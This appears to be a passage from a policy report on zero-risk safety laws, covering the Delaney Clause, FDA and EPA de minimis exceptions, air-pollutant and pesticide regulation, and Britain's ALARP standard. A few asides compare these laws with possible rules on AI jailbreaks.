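In 1995 the FDA turned the *Monsanto* ruling into a general rule that exempts packaging chemicals making up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet (about 1.5 micrograms a day).

FDA scientists chose the figure by looking at the potencies of several hundred known carcinogens. At 0.5 parts per billion, most would carry a lifetime risk below one in a million. The agency can therefore skip testing a chemical at this concentration, because it may not be a carcinogen at all, and if it is, the risk will probably still be negligible.

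This reasoning depends on not knowing whether the chemical causes cancer, which is partly why the rule excludes known carcinogens. For these, the FDA would have to rely on its estimate of the risk, and by 1995 two appeals courts had ruled that a low estimate did not exempt a carcinogen from the Delaney Clause.

The exclusion can look arbitrary. By coincidence, 1.5 micrograms a day is also the dose at which the FDA's higher estimate of p-toluidine's risk reaches one in a million. A packaging company couldn't use the exemption for p-toluidine even at a small fraction of that dose, while an equally potent but untested chemical could qualify.

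### Why the court refused "with some reluctance"

In August 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which it had found to cause cancer in animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. If every American used the orange dye for life, the chance of it causing a single cancer would be about 2%. The FDA called such risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It acknowledged that it would previously have banned both dyes without further discussion, and that a literal reading of the law still required a ban.

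The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In its 1987 decision, the D.C. Circuit disagreed with the FDA about the law but agreed with it about almost everything else. Judge Stephen Williams accepted the estimates for the sake of argument and called the risks trivial. He added that a ban might even make people less safe, because a manufacturer that can't use a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that is poisonous in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The law would allow that substitution because only carcinogens face a zero-risk standard.

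But Williams concluded that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid. It had given the FDA discretion over every other hazard, and in 1960 a House committee rejected every proposal to soften the rule for carcinogens.

The FDA argued that Congress had only refused to let it set "safe" doses, because nobody could identify one in 1960, and that this history didn't cover doses with a measured but tiny risk. Williams agreed that the two kinds of dose were different, but thought the difference hurt the FDA's case. If Congress wouldn't permit a dose that scientists believed to be harmless, it was even less likely to permit one that they expected to cause a few cancers.

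After the lawsuit began, the FDA also published a new interpretation of "induce cancer" as a term of art, so a dye could cause tumours in rats without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The court considered this the same argument "in a new guise". The agency had already explained at some length why the tests showed that both dyes caused cancer.

Williams also tried to explain why a sensible legislature might have wanted such a rule. People in 1960 were frightened of cancer, and members of Congress thought dyes had little value. Sullivan, who later opposed the exception for livestock drugs, had said that if manufacturers couldn't make bright lipsticks safely, "we prefer to do without these particular shades". If the rule turned out badly, the FDA could ask Congress to change it. Williams wrote that the moment to do so "may well have arrived", but he declined to change the rule himself.

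The FDA had relied on *Monsanto*, but Williams replied that nothing in that opinion suggested anyone thought acrylonitrile caused cancer. His reply slightly overstates the difference between the two cases, since Cooper, who had defended the FDA in *Monsanto*, recalled that the agency believed acrylonitrile probably did cause cancer. But the FDA had made no formal finding that it did, and without one the Delaney Clause doesn't apply.

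The court assumed that the risk estimates were accurate, but there were also reasons to doubt them. The FDA's own food safety centre had argued during an earlier review of colours that nobody could calculate such risks. The dyes were complex mixtures, and scientists didn't know which ingredient caused the tumours or how quickly it passed through skin. They knew far too little to support a figure as precise as 1 in 19 billion. Cooper describes overwhelming evidence that the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, or somebody on her immediate staff overruled the centre.

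Cooper also raised what seems to me the strongest objection. The FDA wanted to ignore any cancer risk below one in a million, but it already treated that level as "safe" under the ordinary rules, so the Delaney Clause would never ban anything that those rules allowed. The agency had considered and rejected a cutoff of one in 100 million, under which the clause could still have banned some things that the ordinary rules allowed. On the panel's figures, the orange dye would have passed that test and the red one would have failed.

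The outcome had little to do with the size of the risk. The FDA had to ban Orange No. 17 over an estimated risk of 1 in 19 billion, while Green No. 5 stayed on sale with an impurity whose estimated risk was up to 600 times greater. When the cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, and the Court declined.

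### Pesticides in processed food

Williams had ruled only on colours and did not decide whether the food additive clause allowed de minimis exceptions. That question reached the courts through a dispute over pesticides. In May 1989 the state of California, Public Citizen, a trade union federation and others asked the EPA to withdraw its approval of several carcinogenic pesticides in processed food. The EPA withdrew some approvals and kept others on the ground that the risks were de minimis, as it recounted in the Federal Register (1996).

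The Delaney Clause didn't cover every trace of these pesticides. In *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, James Turner (1998) stresses that the law let residues "flow through" from raw food into processed food. If the EPA allowed a certain concentration on fresh tomatoes, ketchup could legally contain the same concentration. If cooking concentrated the residue beyond that, the pesticide became a food additive and the clause applied.

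In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the EPA's exception, concluding that Congress meant "to ban all carcinogenic food additives, regardless of amount or significance of risk". The case led Congress to remove pesticides from the clause four years later.

Neither ruling automatically undid the exceptions that agencies had already made. In 1985, the FDA had let coffee companies keep using methylene chloride. *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited*, an article on a packaging-law site, quotes the agency's view that a risk of at most one in a million was "effectively no risk". The FDA said almost exactly the same about the dyes, yet the coffee rule was still in force in 2026.

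### Laws that only ask for safety

Courts took a very different view of laws that required safety without defining it. In its 1980 Benzene decision, the Supreme Court considered a limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and concluded that employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible.

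The law called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces. The justices who wrote the main opinion held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could regulate. They said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. That left the agency to argue where the threshold lay within a millionfold range. OSHA then did the risk assessment and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, so for benzene the demand for evidence delayed the protection but didn't weaken it.

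In July 1987, the D.C. Circuit reached a similar conclusion about vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic pipes. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". Environmentalists argued that since nobody knew a safe dose, the EPA had to forbid all emissions. The judges rejected this reading and, citing the Benzene decision, told the EPA to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".

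But the EPA lost too, because it had required the reductions that the best available technology could achieve without first asking whether the remaining emissions were safe. The court ordered it to decide what risk was acceptable without considering cost. After that, it could consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to cut emissions. Three months later, the same court refused to let the FDA decide whether the risk from the two dyes was acceptable.

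### Which wording left room

| Law | Key wording | Could officials ignore a trivial risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety law | "safe or healthful" employment | Yes, and they had to find a significant risk before acting |
| Clean Air Act, on hazardous pollutants | "ample margin of safety" | Yes, once they had decided what risk was acceptable |
| Definition of a food additive | "reasonably be expected" to become part of food | Yes, if the traces were negligible |
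| DES proviso | "no residue" found by an approved method | Only if the approved test didn't detect the residue |
| Delaney Clause | additive "found" to "induce cancer" | Not for the additive itself, but possibly for an impurity |

The word "safe" gave officials discretion because someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. The Delaney Clause also uses the word, but Congress made that decision itself by declaring that a carcinogenic additive is never safe. Officials could decide only the questions that determine whether the ban applies, such as whether a trace counts as an additive, and most of the successful exceptions came from one of those questions.

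If a law required AI safeguards to be "safe" or "adequate", a regulator could probably overlook a jailbreak that gave an attacker nothing useful, but not if the law declared a model unsafe once anybody had found a jailbreak. The stricter law would give developers and officials good reason to argue about what counts as a jailbreak, much as the FDA argued about what it means to "induce cancer".

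## How agencies and companies behaved under zero-risk laws

Officials who can't soften a zero-risk rule can still delay applying it, and companies can arrange their business so that it never applies to them. Both happened often enough to change what these laws achieved. In the best-documented case, pesticides, the Delaney Clause probably kept some safer products off the market.

### The Delaney paradox

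Before 1996, the EPA could hold the same pesticide to two different standards. For residues on raw crops, a 1954 law required the EPA to weigh the danger against the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". If processing the crop concentrated the residue, the Delaney Clause could apply, and the EPA could then no longer consider the benefits. For example, the National Research Council notes that the fungicide benomyl concentrates in processed tomato products. The EPA could consider benomyl's value to growers when it set a limit for fresh tomatoes, but not when it set one for tomato paste.

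Growers often don't know whether their tomatoes will be sold fresh or canned. To avoid confusion, the EPA refused to approve a pesticide residue on a raw crop if it couldn't approve the same residue in the processed food, as Bauer (1997) explains in *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. Without that approval, a company couldn't register the pesticide for use on the crop at all, so a trace in ketchup could also keep it off tomatoes sold fresh.

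The EPA applied this policy to new pesticides but mostly not to old ones. By 1987 it had refused limits for some weak carcinogens, but according to the National Research Council it had never used the clause to revoke an existing limit. It usually said it lacked acceptable data, which was often true. The council's chapter *Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks* covers 115 older pesticides whose files the EPA had checked. Only 23% fully met the requirements for cancer testing, and 36% had no adequate cancer data. New pesticides generally needed two valid cancer studies before they could be sold, so their makers could not use missing data as an excuse.

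Suppose growers use an old fungicide with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and a company invents a replacement with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The council found that the EPA had tolerated risks as high as the old fungicide's. But if the new residue concentrates during processing, the clause requires the EPA to reject the replacement, and the growers keep using a product that is a thousand times riskier. A company that foresees this has little reason to develop the replacement. The agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson (1991) concluded in *The Delaney Clause* that the EPA's use of the clause had slowed the development of safer pesticides.

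The council estimated that about 90% of the dietary cancer risk from pesticides came from residues allowed under limits set before 1978. The estimate is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because any law that requires closer review of new products than of old ones will leave most of the risk with the old ones.

Fungicides accounted for about 60% of the estimated risk but less than 10% of the pesticide that farmers applied. Nine of the worst were close substitutes for each other. If the EPA had banned them one at a time, farmers would have switched to the others, some of which were more dangerous.

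The statute let residues carry over from raw to processed food, which is why Turner denies that there was any paradox. But Bauer points out that the EPA required a separate approval whenever processing raised the concentration, even if it stayed below the raw-food limit. The FDA, which ran the system until 1970, had been less strict about this.

A rule that required only new AI models to be unbreakable would have a similar flaw. It could block a well-defended new model while people kept using older ones that are easier to jailbreak.

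### What the 98% figure measures

The council's best-known finding is that a negligible-risk standard could eliminate 98% of the dietary cancer risk from pesticides, while the Delaney Clause could eliminate only 55%. This comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't prove that a looser rule protects people better, although people sometimes quote it as proof.

The EPA had identified 53 pesticides that might cause cancer, and the council had usable potency figures for 28 of them. It multiplied each pesticide's potency by the amount people would eat if farmers treated every acre of every permitted crop and every residue was at its legal limit. The highest estimated cancer risk was 1 in 660, for the weedkiller linuron. The estimate was 1 in 1,400 for zineb, a fungicide from 1955, and 1 in 3.7 million for the weedkiller glyphosate.

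Adding up all 28 gives 5.84 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. The council used this total only as a benchmark for comparing policies and said it didn't represent anyone's actual risk. Most of the study's assumptions exaggerate the danger, but it also left out drinking water and any interaction between chemicals, which understates it.

The council then worked out how much of the total would disappear under four rules:

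| Standard | Applied to processed foods and the crops they come from | Applied to all foods |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | 55% of the risk removed | 100% removed |
| One in a million | 35% removed | 98% removed |

When both rules cover the same foods, the zero-risk rule necessarily removes more risk. The Delaney Clause did badly because it left out meat, milk and the many fruits and vegetables that the EPA didn't count as having a processed form. These foods carried about 45% of the estimated risk. Most of the improvement comes from covering more foods, though Szmedra and Ferguson attribute the 98% to the switch from zero to negligible risk.

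The main argument for the looser standard is that it revokes fewer legal limits. Applied to all foods, it would have revoked 32% of the limits for these pesticides and removed 98% of the risk. A zero-risk rule would have revoked all of them to remove the remaining 2%. The looser standard could remove so much of the risk because 10 pesticides on 15 foods accounted for nearly 80% of the total.

The council also assumed that the EPA would ignore each pesticide's benefits. It warned that the agency would consider them in practice, so either rule would probably achieve less than the table shows.

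### Why the EPA regulated so few air pollutants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 covered pollutants that can kill or cause serious irreversible illness in small amounts. *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (Graham, 1985) describes how the Senate first wanted to ban all emissions of these pollutants unless the EPA could show that an exception was harmless. The senators expected the list of pollutants to be short, and their report mentioned asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium. The final law dropped the explicit ban and required limits with "an ample margin of safety", but it didn't say whether the EPA could consider cost.

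The EPA held that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk, so reading the law literally would have meant closing the factories that emitted carcinogens. The D.C. Circuit did not reject that reading until 1987, in the vinyl chloride case, so for 17 years officials had to worry that a court would enforce it.

The law let the EPA decide which pollutants to list, but once it listed one, it had to issue strict rules on a short deadline. Officials who didn't want to close an industry could leave the pollutant off the list or ask for another study first. Graham attributes the delays to the design of the law and calls the officials "reasonably well-intentioned".

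By 1981 the EPA had regulated four pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, count seven regulated in the first two decades. Meanwhile the agency was studying 37 others it considered a priority. Estimates of the cancers associated with these ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year, so many people may have died because of the delay.

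A regulator who had to withdraw an AI model as soon as somebody confirmed a jailbreak would have a similar reason not to look for jailbreaks.

### Dwyer and Mendeloff on strict laws

The law professor John Dwyer gave the best-known explanation in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), where he called laws like section 112 "more symbolic than functional". Legislators win credit for promising an environment without risk and leave the agency to decide how much risk people must accept. Campaigners take the promise literally and see any compromise as a betrayal. Companies fear that the agency will take it literally too, so they fight at every stage. The agency can't enforce the law as written without causing severe economic damage, so it does as little as it can.

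John Mendeloff, a policy analyst, argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) that it probably does. His main example was OSHA, the workplace safety agency. Its law didn't require zero risk, but the agency usually sought the strictest limit that would survive in court. By one set of estimates he cites, the arsenic standard cost about $20 million for each cancer death it prevented, and the benzene standard about $19 million. The asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 per death prevented and accounted for almost 90% of the deaths that the five standards in the comparison would prevent.

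The last part of a reduction usually costs the most, so an agency could often save more lives by regulating more substances less strictly. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 workers a year. Cutting exposure to one of them by 95% would save about 95 lives a year. If the agency could use the same effort to cut exposure to all five by 50%, it would save about 250.

Mendeloff gives several reasons why strict rules take more effort. An agency needs stronger evidence to defend them in court and to White House reviewers, and companies are more likely to sue. Industry challenged every major OSHA health standard except the one for acrylonitrile, which didn't require the largest reductions technically possible. Politicians also tolerate very expensive rules only while there are few of them. Many would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers but would balk at $100 billion to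 prevent 10,000, even though the cost per life saved is the same.

Mendeloff admitted that he had "a much weaker empirical case" for the claim that strictness had actually led to more deaths. Politics is an obvious rival explanation. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Unequal Risk* (2015), OSHA issued standards for benzene, arsenic, lead and other substances in the late 1970s under President Carter, but slowed down after President Reagan put a construction executive in charge. The law was the same under both presidents, so its strictness can't explain the slowdown.

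But politics explains the EPA's slow pace under section 112 less well. The agency issued its vinyl chloride standard in 1976 and had not issued another under that section by September 1981. Those years include the whole Carter presidency, when OSHA was at its most productive. The contrast suggests that a law that seemed to require zero emissions was harder to use than one that required what was feasible, though the two agencies also had different staff and different problems.

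### The switch to technology-based limits

*The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* recounts that by the mid-1980s environmental groups were offering to accept limits based on the best available technology if the EPA would list many more pollutants. Congress adopted something similar in 1990.

The new section 112 contained its own list of 189 pollutants, so the EPA no longer had to decide whether to start regulating each one. The agency now sets rules by industry instead of one chemical at a time. The strictest rules apply to "major sources", which AirKnowledge's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Handout* defines as sites that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant, while an existing one generally has to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12% in its industry. The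 EPA can set stricter limits than these minimums after considering cost, but it can't use cost to justify weaker ones.

Technology-based limits can still leave a serious risk. A large refinery with excellent equipment may expose children at a neighboring school to more benzene than a small, dirty plant in the desert would expose anyone nearby. The law therefore requires the EPA, within eight years of setting the technology standard, to examine the residual risk and tighten the limits if they don't provide an ample margin of safety.

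For carcinogens, the EPA checks in the second stage whether the most exposed person still faces a lifetime risk above one in a million. If so, it must consider whether stricter limits are necessary, though exceeding that figure doesn't itself make a plant illegal. In practice, the agency treats about one in 10,000 as the upper end of acceptable risk, then considers whether further cuts are worthwhile.

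The EPA issued roughly a hundred technology standards over the next decade and a half, after seven in the previous two decades. The increase is consistent with Mendeloff's thesis, but Congress had also taken away the EPA's discretion over what to list and set deadlines for whole industries, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the increase came from the looser standard and how much from the loss of discretion. The second stage, where officials again had to judge how much risk was acceptable, went more slowly. The EPA missed many of its deadlines, and environmental groups had to sue.

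### Avoiding the rule and exploiting it

The easiest way for a company to avoid the Delaney Clause is to decide that its ingredient is generally recognised as safe (GRAS). It can rely on experts it has hired. Since 1997 the FDA has invited companies to submit their conclusions, but they don't have to. If the agency questions a conclusion, the company can withdraw its submission and keep selling the ingredient, as long as it still believes that experts agree the ingredient is safe.

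It is hard to know how much of this avoidance the Delaney Clause caused. Approval is slow and expensive for every additive, so a company would want to avoid it even if its ingredient raised no concern about cancer. But the clause gives companies another reason not to seek approval, and a reason not to run cancer tests the law doesn't require.

Pesticide makers had other methods. The environmental writer Donella Meadows, who admired the clause, described some in Meadows (1996), a newspaper column on its repeal for pesticides. The companies pressed regulators to set high limits for raw food so that processed food wouldn't exceed them. This would have been less useful after the EPA began to object to any increase in residues during processing. Meadows also accused the companies of keeping the agencies weak and underfunded, so that nobody collected good data on how processing affects residues.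 The column gives no direct evidence of that, but the data were certainly missing. In the 1980s the EPA's database contained 809 estimates of residues of suspected carcinogens in processed foods, and the agency had set limits for only 31 of those foods.

Campaigners found the clause convenient because once they had shown that an additive causes cancer in animals, they didn't have to argue about doses. Petitions of this kind led the FDA to ban the six flavourings in 2018 and Red No. 3 in 2025, although the agency saw no danger to people from any of them. In *Les v. Reilly*, the 1992 pesticide case, campaigners also forced the EPA to act on risks it considered trivial.

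These campaigns took up officials' time even when the chemical was easy to replace. Petitioners had good reason to choose substances with an old positive animal study, because the legal case was simple. There is no reason to expect those substances to be the most dangerous ones in food.

### The 1996 pesticide law

After *Les v. Reilly*, the campaign group Food and Water said that 35 pesticides were about to become illegal. The food, farm and pesticide industries wanted Congress to intervene, and their bill had about 240 co-sponsors in the House, more than half its members. It would have replaced the clause with an undefined "negligible risk" standard and required the EPA to weigh economic benefits whenever it set a limit.

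Congress instead passed the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which applies one standard to raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". For cancer, this means a lifetime risk of about one in a million, according to EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, an account by a campaign group that supported the final bill. For other harms, the EPA multiplies the usual safety factor of 100 by another 10 to protect children, unless it decides that a different factor is safe for them.

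The EPA must also add up a person's exposure from different sources and count other chemicals that are toxic in the same way. This avoids one weakness of the old system, in which regulators assessed each pesticide on each food more or less separately.

The law dropped almost all consideration of economic benefits. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* notes an exception for pesticides with no demonstrated safe threshold, which the EPA may permit at slightly higher levels. According to EWG, benefits can justify at most double the lifetime cancer risk normally allowed, and supermarkets then have to display the pesticide's name and the crops farmers use it on. Bauer calls the whole law a risk-benefit standard, which seems too strong given how narrow the exception is.

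Bauer also complains, more persuasively, that the new standard depends on estimates scientists can't make with much confidence. The duties to combine exposures and protect children add to the uncertainty. Turner asks whether regulators can measure a one-in-a-million risk at all, and how many cancers the law lets them allow for each pesticide.

The most important change may have been the requirement that the EPA review every existing limit within ten years, starting with the pesticides that posed the greatest risk. By 2006 it had reviewed nearly all of the roughly 9,700 limits and decided to revoke about 3,200. Some of these were for uses that manufacturers had already abandoned. Even so, the Delaney Clause hadn't led the EPA to revoke any limits before the council's 1987 report.

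### How well the defence of a bright line holds up

Defenders of zero-risk rules can accept most of this history and still think the alternatives were worse. They distrust the officials and companies who would operate a more flexible rule, and the pesticide figures partly support that distrust. About 80% of the estimated cancer risk came from raw food, where the EPA could already balance risks against benefits and had permitted some risks of 1 in 10,000. A negligible-risk rule looks good in the council's table partly because the council assumed that officials would enforce it without exceptions.

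Companies could still lobby under zero-risk laws, although a bright line is supposed to make that harder. They could dispute whether there was enough evidence to act, or go to Congress, which kept saccharin on the market. The old pesticides stayed in use for decades under a clause that, on paper, gave officials no discretion. The bright line did make quiet exceptions easier to challenge, because a court could compare the agency's actions with the law's plain text.

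Another argument for a ban is that it spares agencies from basing decisions on dubious numbers. The council's numbers were certainly dubious. It says that its estimates could change by orders of magnitude depending on the method, and that a fuller review of the evidence would probably change its verdict on linuron, the pesticide at the top of its list. But the clause shifted the dispute to whether a pesticide was a carcinogen at all. The council found that the EPA had spent considerable resources on that question, because the ban depended on the answer. Section 112 had the same effect on decisions about which pollutants to list.

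Defenders add that sellers should have to prove their products are safe. This is a good principle, but US law already applied it to every new food additive, whether or not anyone suspected cancer. The clause did little to extend it to products already on sale. Sellers of those products benefited from missing data, and the 1996 law did more to change that by requiring a review.

In *Defending Overstatement* (2006), Giovinazzo agrees with Dwyer that parts of the Clean Air Act demand the impossible, but he defends them because he thinks Congress did this on purpose. Congress expected industry to resist and the EPA to make excuses, so it ruled out the excuses in advance. In his view, the strict wording forces the agency to start regulating, and the courts then let it be practical about the details.

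His main example is the law on common pollutants such as ozone, which requires the EPA to set limits that protect health without considering cost. The EPA accepts that ozone has no clear safe level, so read literally, the law would require a limit of zero, or at least the natural background level. In 1997 the EPA chose 0.08 parts per million instead. Companies argued that this made sense only if the agency was secretly considering cost, and that it should do so openly. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the EPA could not consider cost, and the limit stayed above zero.

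This seems a fair account of how an impossible goal can still be useful. It works for ozone because the EPA must review the limit every five years and can choose one that industry can accept. Neither was true of section 112 before 1990, when the EPA could decline to list a pollutant and feared that listing it would mean a ban. An impossible goal gives an agency more reason to delay if the law allows it to.

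The best evidence for the clause's defenders is the 1996 law itself. Food and Water called the clause "a concrete tool for citizens" to use against Congress and industry, and added that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'" The group opposed the final bill because it gave up the clause. But the groups that supported the bill won strong protections for children in exchange, even though a majority of the House had backed the industry's version. The final version passed the House by 417 votes to 0.

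Companies made concessions in 1996 because they needed Congress to end the clause for pesticides. *Les v. Reilly* had turned it from a neglected rule into a real threat. Meadows called the end of the clause only "a symbolic victory for industry", which had beaten the zero standard long before, but the companies' need for it means the victory was not entirely symbolic.

The clause wasn't the only pressure on Congress. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences published an influential report on pesticides in children's diets, and Congress might have acted on that report even without the clause. The clause had also been law for 34 years before the court gave campaigners leverage by enforcing it against the EPA's exceptions. EWG estimates that it affected only about 80 of some 8,000 uses of pesticides on food. Campaigners could trade the clause for a better law only once, and they have now done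 so for pesticides.

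## ALARP: reducing risk until more effort is grossly disproportionate

Britain had zero-risk safety laws too, and one of them made the ordinary grindstone illegal. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence securely "every dangerous part of any machinery", with no exception for cost or inconvenience. In November 1951, a fitter named Frost was grinding a small piece of metal at a steelworks near Chester when the metal flicked forward and the wheel crushed his thumb. A hood covered most of the wheel, leaving six or seven inches exposed for grinding.

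The trial judge dismissed Frost's claim. He said the employer could have covered the wheel completely, "but then it would be no use as a machine". Two of the three Court of Appeal judges sided with Frost in *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954). The third, Lord Justice Somervell, found it surprising that Parliament should have made using a grindstone a crime. The company then appealed to the House of Lords and lost. The headnote to *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955) lists "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" among the issues, and the Lords didn't accept that as a defence.

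Courts had read the duty this way for decades. Hansard's *The Factories Act 1961 Section 142*, the record of a parliamentary debate, mentions a 1919 ruling that employers had to fence a machine even if doing so was commercially impracticable. A judge in Frost's case reasoned that courts shouldn't weaken a law that protects workers by reading exceptions into it, because Parliament had "found no difficulty" in adding exceptions where it wanted them. *The "reasonably practicable" clause*, from the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, quotes this with approval. Judge Williams gave a similar reason in 1987 when he refused to let the FDA ignore a trivial cancer risk.

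An employer could still argue that a part wasn't "dangerous". According to a case note, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, a part was dangerous if it was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury, and employers had to allow for workers' lapses. The argument was therefore unlikely to succeed for an unguarded grindstone.

Factories kept using grindstones after the ruling, and for the next 15 years its main effect was probably to help injured workers win compensation. In 1970 the government issued special regulations that let employers leave the working part of the wheel exposed. That is still the advice in HSENI's *Abrasive wheels information sheet* (2018), from Northern Ireland's safety regulator.

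### The rival test, from a coal mine

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every tunnel that miners travelled along, but an owner could escape liability by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". After a rock fall killed a miner named Edwards, his widow sued the National Coal Board, and in 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what that phrase meant.

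The judges held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse the sacrifice only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it hadn't shown such a disproportion.

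The word "grossly" makes this different from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a barrier costs £12,000 and prevents injuries worth £10,000. An economist would advise against buying it, but an employer under the *Edwards* test would almost certainly have to buy it. But the defence sometimes succeeds. In 1954 the House of Lords excused the owners of a gypsum mine after a rare flaw in the rock caused a roof fall, because propping up the whole roof against something so unlikely would have been unreasonable.

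In 1974, Parliament applied this test to nearly all work. Two years earlier, a committee under Lord Robens had complained of "too much law of the wrong type". History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* reports that there were nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations, and that a new one took five years on average to go from first draft to law. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act replaced much of this approach with a single duty. Every employer must ensure the health and safety of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so is a crime.

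Section 40 of the Act makes this duty much stronger than it sounds. Once the prosecutor proves that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Criminal laws don't usually put this burden on the defendant, but the Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in 2002. The employer is the one who knows what precautions were available and what they would have cost, so a rule that made the prosecutor prove these things would be very hard to enforce.

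### The three bands

The Act doesn't contain any numbers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, supplied some in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It sorts risks into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Band | Workers | Public | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
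| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Keep reducing the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice and take any further measures that are clearly reasonable |

The upper limits are lenient. A worker who faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for 40 years would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from it. Few people in Britain have jobs nearly that dangerous. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", so most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from the ALARP duty in the middle band.

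The lower limit resembles the one-in-a-million figure that US agencies used for carcinogens, but the British figure is a risk per year and the US one was a risk over a lifetime. Over 70 years, the British limit adds up to about 1 in 14,000, or 70 times the US figure. A US agency with a de minimis exception could stop once it had shown that a risk was below the threshold, whereas a British employer must take a cheap and effective precaution even in the lowest band.

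HSE also considers how many people could die at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site is intolerable if the chance of it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from a cluster of oil and chemical plants to be just tolerable after some improvements, so it seems to reflect only what one government accepted.

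These numbers are all guidelines, and HSE warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks. Some engineers think industry treats them that way anyway, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

ALARP can also lead to a ban. Britain prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen once used to make dyes, because it vaporises so easily that nobody could find reliable controls. The Delaney Clause would also have banned it from food, whether or not anyone could control it.

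Most employers never calculate a risk. HSE expects them to follow established good practice, such as fitting a standard guard on a standard machine, and assumes that whoever wrote the standard has already struck the right balance between risk and cost. An employer can't use a low risk estimate to justify doing less. ALARP also becomes stricter as engineers get better at reducing risks, because a precaution that was grossly expensive ten years ago may be cheap now. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, became stricter because chemists got better at finding traces.

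### What a company must spend to prevent an explosion

Where there is no good practice to copy, or a large investment is at stake, someone has to calculate the costs and benefits. HSE's published example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, so over the plant's 25-year life it is about 1 in 4,000. HSE calculates the expected benefit of eliminating the risk by multiplying the number of casualties by the monetary value of preventing each one and by the 1 in 4,000 probability.

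| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE then multiplies the total by a disproportion factor, which sets how far costs can exceed benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, the company should be willing to spend up to about £93,000. It would therefore have to install a £60,000 shut-off system that eliminated the risk, but could probably refuse if the only solution cost £500,000.

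The value of preventing a death is based on what people will pay for small improvements in safety, and is not a price on anybody's life. If the average person would pay £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one death among them. HSE used £1 million in 2001, and doubled it for cancer because people seemed willing to pay more to avoid dying of it.

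The disproportion factor has a weaker basis. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, says that the factor should be at least 1 and should rise with the risk. It mentions a suggested maximum of 10 but says that nobody has settled how the factor should rise. According to 2006 slides from the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA, the factor is rarely above about 30. With a factor of 30, the company in HSE's example would have to spend up to £278,000, three times the limit with a factor of 10.

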